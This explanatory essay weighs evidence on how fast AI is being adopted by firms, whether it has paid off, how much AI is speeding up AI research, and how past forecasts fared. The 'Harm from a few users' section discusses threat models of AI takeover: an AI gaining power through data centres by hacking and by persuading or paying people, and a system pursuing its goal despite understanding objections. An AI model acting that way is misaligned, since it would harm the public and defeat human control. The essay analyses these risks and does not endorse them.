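Surveys of firms give lower figures. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a quarter of American business establishments were using AI, according to the latest Census Bureau survey. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms themselves predicted six months earlier, so in this case the predictions were too low.

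Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company whose lawyers used a chatbot might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so part of the apparent growth since then comes from the change of wording. About 7% of firms said yes to the old question in early 2025. Using European surveys that asked both kinds of question, the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* estimated that 34% would have said yes to a broader one. That now looks too high, since more than a year later only 25% of American firms said yes to the broader question. European statisticians leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which may explain some of the gap.

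Counting every firm equally also hides how many people work at firms that use AI. In a TechInformed comparison, 18% of American firms used AI, but a survey weighted by employment put the figure at 78%. Both figures can be right, because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only about a quarter of the workforce. The Census figure is therefore a good measure of how many businesses have decided to adopt AI, but not of how many workers could be using it.

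### Whether it has paid

In his October note on company costs, Slok wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Fortune (2026) reported in July that profit margins at the seven largest American technology companies rose from around 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the other companies in the S&P 500 stock index stayed at about 10%. Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was also flat at the other companies. Slok blamed the delay on regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing procedures, which is close to Brooks's account of integration.

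AI could be cutting costs even where margins are flat, because if every firm in an industry saves the same amount, competition may pass the savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is harder to explain this way. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth in both Europe and the United States, but it did not establish that AI was the cause. Industries that were already improving quickly may have been more ready to try it. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expects the investment to pay off eventually, in line with the J-curve.

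### The twenty-year figure

Personal use of AI is spreading faster than Brooks's estimate of 20 years or more for software. It passed 60% of working-age adults about three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, and at the pace of the past two years it would reach 80% in early 2028. Use at work is probably also spreading faster than he estimated, since the same calculation gives 80% of employed adults by 2031, less than nine years after ChatGPT's launch. Growth usually slows once the most eager people have adopted a technology, but it would have to slow a great deal for either kind of use to take 20 years.

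Daily use at work, by contrast, went from almost nothing to 16% of employees in under four years. At that average pace, it would reach half of employees in 2034 and 80% in 2041, about 19 years after launch. This straight-line forecast is crude, because better agents could speed up adoption and many jobs may never require AI every day. Still, Brooks's figure is plausible for daily use at work, and it may even be optimistic for the share of firms that have rebuilt their work around AI. The profit figures are weak evidence about mass adoption because they reflect the reshaping of the economy, the last and longest of his four time scales.

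## What slow deployment shows about forecasts of advanced AI

Slow deployment is direct evidence only against claims that AI will have a rapid impact, because only those claims depend on how soon people put AI to use. It counts against claims of short timelines to advanced AI, or warnings that AI will do great harm, only with an extra premise.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could happen as early as 2027. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Such an AI could exist while most firms were still using their old software. Slow deployment would make these dates less likely only if wide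 adoption had to come first. It may have to, because AI companies need customers' money to buy chips, and engineers discover some faults only when people use a product.

Warnings of danger can be just as urgent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless development slows. Slow adoption by insurers and factories is reassuring only if such an AI would need their equipment or trust to do harm.

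| Type of forecast | Claim | Extra premise needed for slow deployment to count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | AI able to do most human intellectual work will exist within a few years | Developers cannot build it until many people use AI |
| Rapid impact | AI will transform jobs, output or society within a few years of becoming capable | None |
| Danger | AI will cause great harm | The harm requires many users, or AI control of much machinery |

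### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest modern version of Brooks's argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model, innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption and diffusion follow. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention alone does not bring the economic change much closer.

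Limits on the speed of deployment are tightest where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience will want a long trial of the next tool, however good it is.

Suppose, for illustration, that invention takes 5 years and the other three stages take 3, 7 and 15. If AI made invention instantaneous, the economic transformation would still be 25 years away. But short-timeline claims concern only invention, so delays in the other stages don't count against them.

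Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "fast takeoff", in which AI suddenly surpasses people, and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. A reader could disagree with them about both and still accept their account of slow adoption. The median outcome they describe is a future in which AI is far more advanced than today's and people still control it. They give no probabilities, and a median forecast leaves room for less likely outcomes that are much faster or much worse.

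They revised their position in Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of deployment more than AI's abilities will. But they now expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed.

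Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. They accept that AI can speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years, and then ask whether the trials could also be made faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. Norway's taxes on gasoline cars similarly shortened a delay in the switch to electric cars that looked fixed elsewhere. Past delays are a poor guide if people set out to shorten the next one, so "decades" is a less secure forecast than it was in the 2025 essay.

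### Research inside a few laboratories

In 2017 Brooks doubted that AI would soon improve itself because, he wrote, no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. That is no longer true. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

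Brooks's deployment argument does not depend on the remark about code. A bomber stays in service just as long, and a factory costs just as much to rewire, however much a program understands. But Brooks can no longer use that remark as a reason to doubt short timelines.

For AI to be used in AI research, only a handful of laboratories have to adopt it, and their staff build the tools themselves and badly want them to work. Patel reports that the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. Only 16% of American employees overall use AI every day. Laboratories may have to wait for data centres, but they don't have to wait for other businesses, such as insurers, to reorganise their work.

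Patel thinks current AI systems are even better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and a proof can add little to their understanding. AI researchers mostly want to know whether a new training method produces a better model, which they can test by experiment. An AI that tirelessly combines known ideas could therefore be very useful in AI research without any profound new theory.

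The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the current acceleration.

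The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration.

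The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced training that teaches models to reason at length. No coding agent of that time was good enough to explain the jump. Anthropic's models had a similar jump in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

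Even if METR is right, a doubled pace would only fit ten years of progress into five years. Patel's forecast requires the acceleration to continue until one year brings many years' worth of progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

OpenAI's data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, show a much sharper change. The usual measure is

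log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

where N is the number of tokens in a text and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Better predictions give a lower figure. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, which it had tested on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability given to the correct token went from rising 2% a year to rising 17% a year.

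AI assistance is one possible cause. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, instead thinks OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two broader indexes of AI capability show no matching break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively explains this mismatch by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For now, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research.

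In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far less than automating the research. Kavukcuoglu also has an interest in presenting his laboratory's tools as powerful, so his remark is weaker evidence than METR's outside assessment.

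AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. When Kapoor and colleagues tested them on it, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The three researchers see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Patel could reply that much of a laboratory's work is easy to verify, since a new recipe either trains a better model or doesn't. But somebody still has to choose which recipes merit a large experiment.

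AI has probably begun to speed up research at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot determine by how much, and no one has shown that it can replace the researchers. The dispute is about what AI can do, so a survey of how many accountants use chatbots would not help settle it.

Brooks's current doubts about AI progress likewise concern research more than deployment. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (2026), he grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning are having "tremendous success after success". But he compares them with steam power, which transformed the world for two centuries before engineers needed something else for aeroplanes. Current methods may also reach a limit, though he says nobody knows when. He adds that new technologies take decades of sustained effort to become practical. But he also says people have been developing machine learning for 80 years,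 so much of that work is already done. His warning would matter more if the next advance needed a method that nobody has started on.

### Friction or missing ability

Firms may also be slow to use AI because it cannot yet do the work. A firm that could hire an AI as capable as a skilled employee would hardly need to rebuild its procedures, because it could give the AI an account and a manager, as it does with any new hire. If few firms do this, perhaps no such AI exists yet.

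Patel has long held a version of this view. In March 2025 he argued that limited usefulness, rather than cost, was holding AI back, since models were already very cheap and call centres were still fully staffed, according to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025). If he was right, the slow spread of those models is weak evidence about how fast a more capable one would spread.

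The same observation cannot strongly support both explanations. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI can or cannot do a certain job, and then learns that few firms use it for that job. If uptake is certain to be low when AI lacks the ability, and has probability f of being low when AI has it, then

chance that AI lacks the ability = 1 / (1 + f)

Someone who agrees with Brooks about friction might put f, the chance that firms would hold back even from a capable system, at 0.9. Slow uptake then raises the chance that AI lacks the ability only from 50% to 53%. Someone who expects firms to adopt a capable system quickly might put f at 0.2, and the chance then rises to 83%. So a critic who cites slow uptake as proof that advanced AI is far off has to assume that deployment is usually quick, and Brooks argues the opposite.

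Even AI that matched a skilled employee would face friction. Firms know how to check a recruit's references, and courts know whom to blame for a recruit's mistakes. Copies of one AI can also all make the same mistake, as Waymo found with closed freeway lanes, whereas human clerks make different ones. Kapoor and colleagues mention obstacles unrelated to ability, such as bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

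Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He shortened that timeline over about three months, largely because of AI's results in mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that models lack basic learning abilities, and calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he now expects automated research to supply those abilities. His shorter timeline is therefore not evidence that offices are adopting AI faster.

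### Harm from a few users

A criminal with one capable AI can attack thousands of organisations that have never adopted AI. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Brooks's point about wiring is a reasonable objection to the paper-clip story in its literal form, which would take many mines and factories. But an AI could do serious damage through equipment that is already connected, such as a bank's computers or the controls of a power grid. Slow replacement can make this easier, because an attacker who reaches a factory computer whose software has been unsupported for sixteen years can still exploit its known flaws.

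Brooks also dismissed the story because he thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society and yet fail to understand the trouble it was causing. A common answer is that a system might understand people's objections and pursue its goal anyway. The speed of deployment has no bearing on this disagreement.

It is harder to judge whether slow deployment would protect against an AI takeover of the kind Christiano fears, because seizing a government takes more than breaking into its computers. Slow deployment would limit an AI that would gain power through the jobs and machines that people had handed over to it. It would offer much less protection against an AI that could gain power from a few data centres, by hacking and by persuading or paying people to act for it.

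Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that slow diffusion guarantees safety. Their 2025 essay considers accidents, arms races and misuse, and recommends resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that still work when someone misuses them.

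### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's abilities but correctly predicted its limited effect on the economy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. The forecasts came from Todd himself, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events).

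| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
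| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

The biggest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. The car executives on Brooks's list did far worse, as none of their eighteen forecasts came true on time. However, they were promising cars on public roads, whereas much of Todd's comparison concerns results on tests.

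Revenue is the exception, since it comes from customers, and it also beat most forecasts. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 was probably too high. The early growth weakens the idea that slow adoption will leave laboratories short of money.

AI revenue can grow fast while economic figures stay flat. Revenue of $100 billion is less than a tenth of 1% of world output, which is more than $110 trillion a year. The share of work tasks is also small. If AI halved the time needed for 5.7% of all work, the total would take about 3% less time, and because of the J-curve, part of that gain could be missing from the economic figures for years.

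The missing effects on GDP and employment fit Brooks's argument but do little to confirm it, because people who expect an upheaval in the 2030s did not expect one by now either. If the two companies' revenue doubled every year from July 2026, it would pass a tenth of today's world output in 2033. That growth would be much faster than Brooks allows, and it would require customers to hand over far more of their work to AI each year.
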